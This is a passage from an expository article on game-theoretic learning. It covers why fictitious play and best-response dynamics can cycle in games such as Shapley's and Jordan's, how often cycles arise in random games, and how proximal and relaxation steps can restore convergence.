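From the fifth run on, each run's length is the length of the previous run, plus the length of the run three places back, plus 3. The run lengths therefore eventually grow by a constant factor $\theta \approx 1.466$, the real solution of $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$, and each lap takes almost ten times as long as the previous one.

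In this game the latest run always makes up about a third of the history, so the frequencies keep moving, whereas in matching pennies its share becomes negligible. At round 641 the row player has chosen action 1 in 12% of rounds. By round 1,419, after two more runs, that share has risen to 60%. Eventually each action's share swings between about 13% and 59% and never settles at a third.

Shapley proved that this failure doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose against each action of the opponent, a player gets $a$ for its best reply, $b$ for the action it is about to leave on the cycle, and $c$ for the remaining one, with $a > b > c$. (Shapley also let these payoffs differ from action to action.) While play is at 11, the row player's action 1 gains $a - c$ per round on action 3. While play is at 13, action 3 gains $a - b$ per round on action 1. Since action 1 was doing at least as well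 as action 3 when the run at 11 began, action 3 has to make up all it lost during that run before the row player switches to it. So the run at 13 is at least $(a-c)/(a-b)$ times as long as the run at 11.

The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring runs. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, each run is at least twice as long as the one before. In the table above, $b$ and $c$ are both 0 and the ratio is exactly 1, so proving that the runs grow requires the more precise count from the recurrence. The argument holds however ties are broken, and with small changes it also covers alternating moves and continuous-time play.

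Both players do better in this cycle than at the equilibrium. One player or the other earns 1 in every round, and in the long run each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium. The four Cournot firms, by contrast, did worse by cycling than they would have at equilibrium.

### Three players with two actions each

When two players have two actions each, the frequencies of their actions always converge, apart from exceptional cases with ties. J. S. Jordan showed in 1993 that the frequencies can fail to converge with three players. In the simplest version of his game, each player shows heads or tails. The first wins by matching the second, the second by matching the third, and the third by differing from the first. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time.

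If all three players show heads, only the third wants to change. Once the third shows tails, only the second wants to change, and then only the first. When all three show tails, they switch back to heads in the same order, so the cycle has six profiles.

Starting from three heads, with the same rule for ties as before, fictitious play stays at successive profiles for 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40, 66 and 108 rounds. From the fourth run on, each run is 2 rounds longer than the previous two combined. In matching pennies, a player's surplus of heads or tails builds up for one run and the next run undoes it. Here, because there is another player in the chain, the surplus builds up for two runs before a single run undoes it. The ratio between successive run lengths approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, and each lap takes about 18 times as long as the last. Eventually, each player's share of heads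 swings between about 19% and 81%.

Two of the three players win in every round of the cycle, whereas at equilibrium the average number of winners is 1.5. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that in one family of games with this structure, the total payoff on the cycle can exceed the equilibrium total by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Failing to coordinate

Fictitious play can fail even in coordination games, in which the players have the same number of actions and always do best by matching. Shapley thought it could fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. But in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young (1996) found coordination games in which players who remember the whole history of play never match. If one player instead responds only to the other's last action, the two coordinate after a single move.

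In the doctrines game, two groups of academics repeatedly announce a position. There are three doctrines, A, B and C, and each has two variants. If both groups announce the same doctrine, each earns 24 when their variants match and 6 when they differ. If they announce different doctrines, one group earns 18 and the other earns nothing, whichever variants they announce. B earns the 18 against A, C earns it against B, and A earns it against C.

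Two extra actions, used only to break ties, start the groups on different variants of A. Each group then keeps switching to the variant the other has just announced, so they swap variants and continue to disagree. Over two rounds, staying with A yields 24 + 6 = 30 against the other group's announcements, while B yields 18 + 18 = 36. Both groups eventually move to B, again on different variants, then later to C and back to A.

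The first three disputes last 2, 14 and 74 rounds. After that, the length of each dispute is six times the previous length minus five times the length before that, so the fourth lasts 374 rounds. Each dispute eventually lasts about five times as long as the previous one, and the frequencies never settle.

Foster and Young point out that a small change in the payoffs can break the pattern in this example, and that a single deviation by either group can lead the two to agree permanently. They therefore built a second game, in which two people who aren't allowed to talk choose places on a merry-go-round. Sitting side by side is best for both, and sitting on opposite sides is almost as good because they can see each other easily. If the number of places is odd and at least seven, some starting histories lead the two to keep moving round the circle forever, about half a turn apart. They take turns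 moving one place at a time, and the time they spend in each arrangement more than doubles every two moves.

In both games the players cycle because they never forget. Foster and Young show that players who eventually forget old actions and occasionally make small random mistakes learn to coordinate in the long run.

### Which cycles are stable

Each of these examples needed its own proof. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a general test for whether play will follow a given cycle. The test is for continuous-time best-response dynamics, which follow the same paths as continuous-time fictitious play but at a different speed.

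Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned against the opponents' play so far, and uses the action with the highest total. While play stays at one profile, every total grows at a constant rate, until another action's total catches up with that of the action some player is using and that player switches. The totals at each switch are a linear function of the totals at the previous switch, so a matrix represents each step of the cycle, and the product of these matrices represents a whole lap.

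Biggar and Papadimitriou call a cycle stable if, for some open set of starting points, play follows the cycle forever and the totals approach the same proportions from every point in that set. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, a cycle is stable exactly when the largest eigenvalue of its lap matrix is a single real number above 1 and the matching eigenvector describes totals from which play goes round the cycle, spending positive time at every profile. Checking these conditions takes polynomial time in the size of the problem.

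Jordan's game gives a small illustration. In continuous time each run is exactly as long as the previous two together, so one step turns the last two run lengths $(r, s)$ into $(r+s, r)$. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue is the golden ratio. Over six steps the lengths grow by $1.618^6 \approx 17.9$. In the Cournot game, an eigenvalue above 1 in size meant that play moved away from the equilibrium. Here it means that the runs keep getting longer, so a small disturbance matters less and less and play stays on the cycle.

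Cycles of four profiles are different. Let $\alpha_i$ be the payoff that the switching player gains by moving on from profile $i$, and let $T_i$ be the time that play spends there, with $T_5$ the time at the first profile on the next lap. Each player builds up a lead for one action at one profile and loses it at the next, so

$$\alpha_4T_1 = \alpha_2T_2,\quad \alpha_1T_2=\alpha_3T_3,\quad \alpha_2T_3=\alpha_4T_4,\quad \alpha_3T_4=\alpha_1T_5 .$$

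Multiplying the four equations cancels every $\alpha$ and leaves $T_5 = T_1$. Every lap takes the same time, whatever the payoffs, so each lap is a smaller share of the history than the one before, and the frequencies converge. In the version with separate rounds, players overshoot slightly before they switch, which is why the runs in matching pennies grow by two. Krishna and Sjöström showed in 1998 that the frequencies never converge in this way along longer cycles in a two-player game whose equilibrium uses every action. Biggar and Papadimitriou extend this result to more players.

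They also show that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology in which an action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The replicator dynamic is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a widely used learning algorithm. A replicator player always gives every action some probability, which depends exponentially on the action's running total of payoffs. As the totals grow, the leading action takes nearly all the probability, so the player behaves almost exactly like a best responder. Smoothing the best response in this way therefore doesn't remove a stable cycle.

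Some cycles can be analyzed without calculating eigenvalues. A game's preference graph has an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player can make that change without losing payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. A pure equilibrium where any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff is a sink equilibrium with one member. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle of more than four profiles is always stable, and that it attracts all nearby play under the replicator dynamic. A four-profile cycle that no arrow leaves also attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamic, but it isn't stable in their sense because play can follow infinitely many different loops around it.

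The cycles in Shapley's game (when $b > c$) and Jordan's game have no exits, so the theorem covers both. Only the order of the payoffs matters, whereas earlier proofs for Jordan's game relied on payoffs of 0 and 1, on symmetry, or on a special family of payoffs.

However, a cycle can be stable even when players could profitably leave it. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, studied a family of games that depends on a number $\beta$ between −1 and 1 and includes Shapley's game at $\beta = 0$. When $\beta$ is negative, no profitable deviation leads out of the six-profile cycle, and play ends up on it from any start away from the equilibrium. When $\beta$ is positive, players can profitably leave the cycle at every profile, but play still typically ends up there until $\beta$ reaches about 0.618. At that value the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so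 the frequencies of play converge to the equilibrium, though without any regular pattern. For $\beta$ between about 0.618 and 0.915, play is chaotic. Above 0.915, it typically settles into a different six-profile cycle, in which each player tries to stay one step ahead of the other. All these games have the same number of actions and the same equilibrium, so the differences in behavior come from the payoffs alone.

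Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proposed sink equilibria in 2005 to predict what happens in games where play doesn't settle. Some researchers go further and argue that stable cycles are as much a solution to a game as its equilibria are. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, for instance, regarded the cycle in Shapley's game as a much better candidate for its solution than the unstable equilibrium. But researchers have to find a cycle before they can use it to predict play. Biggar and Papadimitriou's test checks a cycle that is already known, and they leave open how hard it is to find one or to tell whether a game has any.

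### How common are cycles?

The games above were designed to prevent convergence. To learn how typical they are, researchers draw every payoff independently at random and study what happens in most of the resulting games. Nearly all of this work concerns players who best respond only to the latest profile, but the results also bear on learning from history. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) cites simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which a two-player game's best-response cycles predicted whether fictitious play and several other learning rules would converge.

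About 63% of large random games have at least one pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises (the exact limit is $1 - 1/e$). *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether play finds such an equilibrium depends heavily on the order in which the players move.

When more than two players take turns in a fixed order, the probability that they reach a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. Heinrich and colleagues prove that it is below 4% with 30 players and two actions each. If a random player moves at each step instead, play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium when there is one, so the overall probability is close to 63%. Amiet and colleagues proved this for games with many players and two actions per player. For more actions, the evidence comes from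 simulations by Heinrich and colleagues, which show the same pattern even in quite small games.

Often, a player could improve by leaving a cycle at one of its profiles, but under a fixed order that player's turn never comes at that profile. Under a random order, the player eventually gets to move there. Heinrich and colleagues also tried repeating sequences of players with some random turns mixed in. Longer random stretches led to equilibrium more often, but the successful runs took more steps on average.

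With two players, the order of moves makes no difference, because a player who moves twice in a row repeats its best response. If both have $m$ actions, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium from a random start is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ for large $m$, or about 18% for 100 actions. As in the birthday problem, each new response is in effect a random draw, and play starts to repeat as soon as a player returns to an action it has already used. This typically happens within about $\sqrt{2m}$ moves, or 14 moves for 100 actions. A pure equilibrium is only one of the ways play can start repeating, and for large $m$ a cycle of four profiles, or one of six, is about as likely.

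Convergence from every starting point is rarer still. Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, prove that if players move in a fixed order, the share of games that always converge goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. Their formula for two players gives a share of 87.5% with two actions each, about 39% with ten, and about 5% with 100. With three players and two actions each, the share is about 70%.

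Best-responding players can often reach equilibrium if each sometimes repeats its last action by chance, a form of inertia that Huck and colleagues imposed on their experimental markets. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2026), Johnston, Savery and colleagues prove that best response with inertia reaches a pure equilibrium with certainty in nearly all games that have one, provided that there are many players compared with the number of actions. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

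The proof relies more on the structure of the games than on the rule. Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if players can get from every profile that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium by best-responding one at a time. They show that nearly all games with a pure equilibrium and enough players are connected. With inertia, there is always some chance that only the next player in such a chain moves at each step, so play must eventually complete a chain and reach a pure equilibrium.

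Almost all games in this setting have cycles, but in a connected game play can leave any cycle, because each profile on it has a path to an equilibrium. Traps like those in Shapley's and Jordan's games are therefore unusual among random games with many players and a pure equilibrium. The result doesn't cover the remaining 37% or so of games, which have no pure equilibrium. It also can't extend to every game that has one, since Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no comparably simple rule can reach a pure equilibrium in all of them. Johnston and colleagues don't say how long play takes to reach equilibrium. If the number of players stays fixed while the number of actions grows, the share of connected games among those with a pure equilibrium stays below one.

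Real games also have more structure than games with independent random payoffs. Karelas and colleagues study how structure changes the cycles when two players, each with $n$ actions, take turns responding to each other. They count a pure equilibrium as the shortest possible cycle, since both players keep repeating the same actions. The figures for all cycles in the first three rows are approximations for large $n$.

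| Type of game | Average number of pure equilibria | Average number of cycles, including pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 1 | $\tfrac12 \ln n$ |
| Symmetric (the players can swap roles) | $2 - 1/n$ | $\tfrac34 \ln n$ |
| Zero-sum | $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$ | $\tfrac12 \ln n$ |
| Common interest (identical payoffs) | $n^2/(2n-1)$ | $n^2/(2n-1)$ |

In the first three types, the longest cycle typically involves a number of actions proportional to $\sqrt n$. Zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium when $n$ is large, and with ten actions each, only about one in 9,000 does. Players who respond to the latest action will therefore almost certainly cycle in these games. Robinson proved, however, that fictitious play always brings the frequencies to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

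Common-interest games have no cycles except their pure equilibria, and there are about $n/2$ of those. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini on games in which the two players' payoffs at each profile are identical with probability $p$ and independent otherwise. For any $p$ above zero, the probability that best responses reach a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of actions grows.

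## Does a penalty on moving far from the last choice restore convergence?

Fictitious play steadies the dynamics by having players respond to their opponents' whole past. The proximal response instead keeps each player close to its own last choice, and a smaller τ keeps it closer. This restores convergence in the four-firm market and some pursuit games, but in other games no value of τ does.

### More firms need more caution

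In the quantity game, the slope of firm $i$'s cost in its own output is $F_i = x_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}x_j - 1$, and its best response is $x_i - F_i$. The proximal response goes only part of the way there:

$$x_i' = x_i - s\,F_i, \qquad s = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau},$$

or to zero if this is negative. The plain best response is the limiting case $s = 1$.

As before, any set of errors splits into gaps between firms, which sum to zero, and an error that all firms share. A gap $e_i$ contributes $e_i/2$ to $F_i$, so each round multiplies it by $1 - s/2$, which is between 1/2 and 1. A shared error $e$ contributes $\tfrac{N+1}{2}e$, so each round multiplies it by $1 - \tfrac{N+1}{2}s$. This factor stays above −1 only if $s < 4/(N+1)$, or equivalently $\tau(N-3) < 4$.

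With three firms, play converges for every $\tau$, even though plain best responses cycle. With more firms, it converges only if $\tau < 4/(N-3)$. The limit is 4 for four firms, 2 for five and 0.04 for 103. Below this limit, play converges from every starting point, because cutting negative values off at zero never moves two profiles further apart.

If four firms start at zero with $\tau = 1$, they each produce 0.5, then 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, approaching 0.4 instead of alternating between 0 and 1.

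Small steps, however, close the gaps between firms more slowly than plain best responses, which halve them every round. The best guaranteed speed comes from $\tau = 4/(N-2)$, just under the limit, and the error is then multiplied by $N/(N+2)$ each round. With 100 firms, the error falls by about 2% per round, so halving it takes about 35 rounds.

The same trade-off arises when users send data through one server, the setting of *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (Su and van der Schaar, 2009). User $n$'s payoff is its own rate, raised to a power $\beta_n$, times the server's unused capacity. Simultaneous best responses converge if and only if the sum of $\beta_n/(1+2\beta_n)$ over all users is below 1. Each term is less than 1/2, so best responses always converge with two users. If every $\beta_n$ is 1, the best responses are those of the quantity game in other units, and three users are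 again exactly at the boundary, with a sum of 1.

Su and van der Schaar prove that partial steps towards the best response converge for any number of users if the steps are small enough. A partial step of size $s$ replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the best-response map with $1 - s + s\lambda$, which lies between 1 and $\lambda$. In their game every $\lambda$ is real and below 1, so a small enough $s$ gives a value just under 1, even when $\lambda$ is far below −1.

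### How much caution the pursuit game needs

In the pursuit game the eigenvalues are imaginary, because play rotates. The proximal responses are

$$x' = \frac{x - \tau y}{1+\mu\tau}, \qquad y' = \frac{y + \tau x}{1+\mu\tau}.$$

Squaring and adding shows that a simultaneous round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}/(1+\mu\tau)$. The numerator comes from the rotation, which pushes play outward, and the denominator from each player's own cost, which pulls it in. The factor is below 1 when $1 + \tau^2 < (1+\mu\tau)^2$, or

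$$\tau < \frac{2\mu}{1-\mu^2} \qquad \text{if } \mu < 1.$$

When $\mu$ is 1 or more, the dynamics converge for every $\tau$. At $\mu = 1/2$, where plain best responses double the error each round, $\tau$ must be below 4/3. At $\mu = 0.1$, it must be below about 0.2. Convergence is fastest at $\tau = \mu$, which multiplies the error by $1/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$ each round. This factor is 0.894 for $\mu = 1/2$ but 0.995 for $\mu = 0.1$, so a game with weak own costs needs small steps and still converges slowly.

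Taking turns made plain best responses diverge faster in this game, but it makes play with the penalty more stable. When players alternate, the eigenvalues of a full round lie inside the unit circle whenever $\tau < 2/(1-\mu)$. At $\mu = 1/2$, this raises the limit on $\tau$ from 4/3 to 4.

### When players have no cost of their own

As μ falls to 0, the limit on τ for simultaneous play also falls to 0. At μ = 0, the costs are $xy$ and $-xy$, and (0, 0) is still the only equilibrium. A player has no best response when the other's choice is nonzero, because moving farther in one direction always lowers its cost. The proximal response still exists, and is $x - \tau y$ for the first player and $y + \tau x$ for the second.

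When both players move at once, their distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ per round, whatever τ is. Their combined step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current profile, so it ends farther from the equilibrium. A heavier penalty (a smaller τ) slows this growth but does not stop it. With $\tau = 0.1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per round, but by 37% over a full turn around the equilibrium, which takes about 63 rounds.

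Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this happens in every game with costs $x\cdot Ey$ and $-x\cdot Ey$, where $x$ and $y$ are vectors and $E$ is an invertible matrix. Their result is for gradient steps, which are the same as proximal responses here because each cost is linear in the player's own choice. Giving the players different step sizes doesn't help either, since the eigenvalues depend only on the product of the two step sizes.

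If the choices must stay between −1 and 1, this game is matching pennies, where $x$ and $y$ are each player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails. Proximal play spirals outward until a choice reaches 1 or −1. After that, the pair of choices stays at least 1 away from equilibrium, because each round either moves the pair farther away or leaves at least one choice at 1 or −1.

If the players alternate, the quantity $x^2 - \tau xy + y^2$ never changes. For τ below 2 its level curves are ellipses, so play circles the equilibrium forever without converging or diverging. With $\tau = 1$, play from (1, 0) goes through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0). At $\tau = 2$ the level curves are parallel lines, and play diverges from almost every start. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) notes that alternating steps are widely used to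 train generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks with opposed goals), although most of the theory concerns simultaneous steps.

One response is to add an artificial penalty on each player's own choice. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies smoothed best responses, in which the penalty depends on the player's current choice, not its last one. The pursuit game is the zero-own-cost game with such a penalty of strength μ. These penalties usually shift the resting point away from the true equilibrium, so a designer would want them small. But as the penalty shrinks, the dynamics become less stable and cycle more, consistent with the limit $2\mu/(1-\mu^2)$.

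### Three players in a ring

The same failure can occur with three players. Let player $i$'s cost be $x_i(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1})$, with player 1 following player 3. Each player gains by raising its choice when the player before it has chosen more than the player after it. The costs always sum to zero, and the equilibria are the profiles in which all three choices are equal.

Simultaneous proximal responses leave the average choice unchanged and multiply the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+3\tau^2}$ each round. With $\tau = 1$ this factor is 2, so the choices move from (1, 0, −1) to (0, 2, −2), then (−4, 4, 0), then (−8, 0, 8).

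As before, taking turns stops the growth but does not produce convergence. With $\tau = 1$, play starting at (1, 0, −1) moves through (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0) and returns to its start after four rounds.

Adding $\mu x_i^2/2$ to each cost makes the all-zero profile the only equilibrium, and simultaneous play then converges if $\tau < 2\mu/(3-\mu^2)$. At $\mu = 1/2$ this limit is about 0.36, compared with 1.33 for two players, so the larger group again needs a smaller $\tau$.

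### Responding to the others' new choices

The joint proximal step keeps the same penalties but moves all players to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In the zero-own-cost game, the new choices satisfy

$$x' = x - \tau y', \qquad y' = y + \tau x'.$$

The equations are the same as for separate proximal responses, except that $y'$ and $x'$ replace $y$ and $x$ on the right. Solving them shows that each step divides the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, whereas each separate step multiplies it by the same factor.

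The symmetry can be explained by running the joint step backwards. Its equations rearrange to $x = x' + \tau y'$ and $y = y' - \tau x'$, which describe a separate proximal step, with the costs reversed in sign, from the new profile to the old one. Every such step increases the distance from equilibrium, so the joint step must decrease it. Zhang and Yu use the same inversion to prove that the joint step converges for all their games.

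In separate proximal play, the penalty keeps each player close to its own last choice, but the player still responds to choices that the others are about to change. The penalty makes the resulting error smaller without removing it. If the players' own costs pull play inward strongly enough, small errors do not prevent convergence, but without that pull even tiny errors accumulate.

The table gives the factor by which the error changes in the long run per round in the pursuit game with $\mu = 1/2$.

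| τ | Separate, simultaneous | Separate, taking turns | Joint step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 2.43 | 0.09 |

The joint step improves as τ grows because the penalised game comes closer to the original one, but this also makes each step harder to compute. In the limit, a single step solves the whole game. Beyond these examples, the joint step converges for every τ in any monotone game that has an equilibrium.

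However, Zhang and Yu point out that people rarely use the joint step in practice because the new choices appear on both sides of the equations. Players can get around this by keeping their anchors, the past choices to which the penalty ties them, fixed for several rounds while they respond to one another. In the zero-own-cost game with $\tau = 1/2$ and anchors at (1, 0), the responses run through (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375) and approach the joint step, (0.8, 0.4). The error shrinks by a factor of $\tau$ per round, so the responses converge if $\tau < 1$. If the players then move their anchors to the new point and repeat, they reach the equilibrium, whereas players who move their anchors every round with the same $\tau$ spiral outward.

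*Competitive Gradient Descent* (2019) proposes a method in which both players move each round to the equilibrium of a simplified local game with quadratic penalties. This equilibrium has an explicit formula. The local game keeps the interaction between the players, so the method reproduces the joint step exactly in the zero-own-cost game. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the extra-gradient and optimistic gradient methods, which need only gradients, also approximate the joint step.

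### Averaging the new response with the old choice

Relaxation is another cautious method, in which a player computes the full best response and then moves only a fraction $s$ of the way there. It coincides with the proximal response when the player's own cost is quadratic and curves equally in every direction, as in the quantity game, but the two can differ sharply otherwise. Fictitious play is relaxation applied to frequencies, with $s = 1/t$ in round $t$. In matching pennies, it brings the frequencies to equilibrium, while simultaneous proximal play stays away from equilibrium forever.

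Başar (1987), in *Relaxation Techniques and Asynchronous Algorithms for On-line Computation of Non-cooperative Equilibria*, finds the limits of relaxation for two players whose best responses are straight lines. Let $c$ be the product of the two slopes, which is $-1/\mu^2$ in the pursuit game. Plain best responses converge only if $c$ is between −1 and 1, whether the players move simultaneously or in turn.

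Suppose the players take turns, and one best-responds fully while the other moves only a fraction $s$ of the way to its best response. Each round then multiplies the second player's error by $1 - s(1-c)$. If $c$ is below 1, play converges for every positive $s$ below $2/(1-c)$, and $s = 1/(1-c)$ makes the factor zero. In the pursuit game with $\mu = 1/2$, $c$ is −4, so the ideal fraction is one fifth. From (0.1, 0.1), the first player moves to −0.2, which makes the second player's best response −0.4. Moving one fifth of the way from 0.1 to −0.4 takes the second player to 0, and the first player moves to 0 on its next turn.

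The large and small investors in the earlier example also have $c$ of about −4. Near their equilibrium, the dynamics would converge if either of them moved less than two fifths of the way to its best response at each step.

The cautious player doesn't need to know $c$ exactly. If it knows only that $c$ is between −9 and 1, any fraction below 0.2 works. When both players move at once, Başar's method can still reach the equilibrium in two rounds for any negative $c$, but with unusual weights. At $c = -4$, one player moves about 11% of the way to its best response, and the other overshoots, moving 189% of the way.

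These results depend on the players updating in sync. If players who would otherwise move simultaneously update at irregular times and may use old information, relaxation doesn't widen the range of $c$, and convergence again requires $c$ to lie between −1 and 1.

When $c$ is above 1, moving part of the way to the best response can't reach equilibrium, because each round takes play further from it on the same side. The remedy is to move away from the best response. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2018) build an algorithm on this idea in *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*. In one of their games, the first player's best response is twice the second's choice, and the second's is three times the first's. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and $c$ is 6. If the first player is at 1, the second moves to 3, and the first player's best response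 becomes 6. Moving away from 6 by one fifth of the gap takes the first player from 1 to 0.

The reversed rule is hard to see as a description of behaviour. If choices had to lie between −1 and 1, this game would also have equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Ordinary best responses would converge to one of these, while the reversed rule would move towards the one equilibrium that ordinary best responses move away from.

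*Best response algorithms in ratio-bounded games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2020) extends the analysis to nonlinear best responses. Let $h(x)$ be the first player's best response to the second's best response to $x$. Suppose $h$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, where $L$ may exceed 1, so $h$ need not be a contraction. Suppose also that $(h(x)-h(y))\cdot(x-y)$ is at most $m$ times the squared distance between $x$ and $y$, with $m$ below 1. In one dimension, this means the slope of $h$ never exceeds $m$, although it can be steeply negative.

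If the first player moves a fraction $s$ of the way to $h(x)$, expanding the square shows that the squared distance between two starting points changes by at most a factor of

$$(1-s)^2 + 2s(1-s)m + s^2L^2 .$$

For small $s$ this is about $1 - 2s(1-m)$, which is below 1. It stays below 1 as long as $s < 2(1-m)/(1+L^2-2m)$. In one of their examples, $L = 32/15$ and $m = -1/5$, so averaging is guaranteed to converge for $s$ below about 0.40. The same argument proves that the equilibrium exists and is unique.

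If the slope of $h$ can lie on both sides of 1, convergence is not guaranteed in general. Caruso and colleagues give games of this kind with no equilibrium, with three, and with infinitely many. They also give one with a unique equilibrium, where $h(x) = 1.5x - \cos x$, and show that no choice of $s$ gives a contraction. Play can still converge without a contraction. If the first player moves away from $h(x)$ by half the gap between $x$ and $h(x)$, its next choice is $0.75x + 0.5\cos x$. This function is increasing and crosses the diagonal only once, from above, so play approaches the equilibrium steadily from any start.

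With three players, the same degree of caution for everyone can fail to restore convergence even when each player has a substantial own cost. Suppose each player's best response is $-r$ times the choice of the player before it in a ring. Two of the eigenvalues of simultaneous best responses then have real part $r/2$. A partial step of size $s$ can bring an eigenvalue inside the unit circle only if its real part is below 1, so $r$ must be less than 2. At $r = 2$, the distance from equilibrium can grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+3s^2}$ per round, just as in the ring with no own costs.

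Başar discusses rings with unequal weights and gives weights meant to stabilise the case where the three slopes multiply to −4. With the printed weights, one eigenvalue is about 2.03, so the dynamics still diverge. They converge if all three players move a tenth of the way to their best responses at each step.

### Who would be this cautious?

A player who finds change costly has a reason to move slowly, as Attouch's account of inertia suggests, but the cost need not be as large as convergence requires. In the quantity game, the largest safe τ depends on how many rivals a firm has, while the firm's cost of changing its output depends on its own factory and need not change when more firms enter.

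A player might also be cautious because it expects the others to move. If four firms start at zero and three stay there, the fourth does best by producing 1, which gives it a cost of −0.5, compared with −0.375 for producing 0.5. If the other three jump to 1, producing 1 costs it 1 and producing 0.5 costs it 0.375. Başar interprets the weight on a player's old choice as doubt about whether the other's announced choice is accurate. He concedes that there may be other interpretations, since his weights are sometimes negative or above 1.

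In Su and van der Schaar's model, each user believes that others will react to its moves, so it overestimates how much capacity an increase in its own rate would use up. Users therefore restrain themselves, and their best responses can converge without any penalty. The point they reach is generally not a Nash equilibrium, but with suitable beliefs, no user can do better than at that point without making another worse off.

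Small deviations from equilibrium can also die out when only some firms are cautious. Suppose some of the four firms move halfway to their best responses and the rest move all the way. With one cautious firm, small deviations still grow by about 22% per round. With two, they shrink by at least 7% per round, even though the other two firms respond fully.

McManus and Quandt showed in 1961 that moving only part of the way towards the best response could stabilise such a market. But a proximal penalty cannot explain why people in the experiment by Huck and colleagues sometimes moved away from their best responses, because a proximal response never leaves a player worse off than staying put, given the others' last choices.

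An algorithm designer can make the agents' updates cautious. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* combines two ways of doing this: the agents compute proximal responses, which penalize moving far from their last choices, and then average those responses with their old choices. Berridge and Krawczyk's *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria* uses relaxation to compute equilibria of games with many players, including games in which one player's choice limits what the others may do.

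The designer still has to choose how strongly to hold players near their last choices. Başar's best weights depend on both players' costs, so he suggests that a third party who knows those costs could calculate the weights and send them to the players. *Inexact and Distributed Best-Response Schemes for Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Shanbhag, Lei and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a sufficient condition for convergence that compares the curvature of each player's own cost with the other players' influence on that cost.

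## How weak must the players' influence on one another be?

The oldest way to prove convergence is to compare each player's own curvature with its rivals' influence. If every reaction is smaller than the changes that caused it, the reactions shrink to zero. Gabay and Moulin made this argument in 1980 for games in which a player's own choice affects the slope of its cost more than all its rivals' choices combined. In 2009 Facchinei and Pang turned the comparison into a test on a single matrix, and Scutari and colleagues extended it to players who move at irregular times and use outdated information.

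### Measuring curvature and influence

For the test, let $\alpha_i$ be the smallest curvature of player $i$'s cost in that player's own choice, over all allowed profiles. Let $\beta_{ij}$ be the most that a unit change in player $j$'s choice can change the slope of player $i$'s cost in player $i$'s own choice. If choices are single numbers, $\alpha_i$ is the smallest value of $\partial^2 f_i/\partial x_i^2$ and $\beta_{ij}$ is the largest absolute value of $\partial^2 f_i/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. If choices are vectors, $\alpha_i$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives in $x_i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the largest factor by which the matrix of cross-derivatives can stretch a vector.

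Scutari and colleagues arrange these numbers in two matrices. For three players they are

$$\Upsilon = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 & -\beta_{12} & -\beta_{13} \\ -\beta_{21} & \alpha_2 & -\beta_{23} \\ -\beta_{31} & -\beta_{32} & \alpha_3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta_{12}/\alpha_1 & \beta_{13}/\alpha_1 \\ \beta_{21}/\alpha_2 & 0 & \beta_{23}/\alpha_2 \\ \beta_{31}/\alpha_3 & \beta_{32}/\alpha_3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

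Each entry of $\Gamma$ limits how far one player moves in response to another. If player $j$ moves by one unit, player $i$'s slope changes by at most $\beta_{ij}$, and player $i$ can undo that change by moving at most $\beta_{ij}/\alpha_i$.

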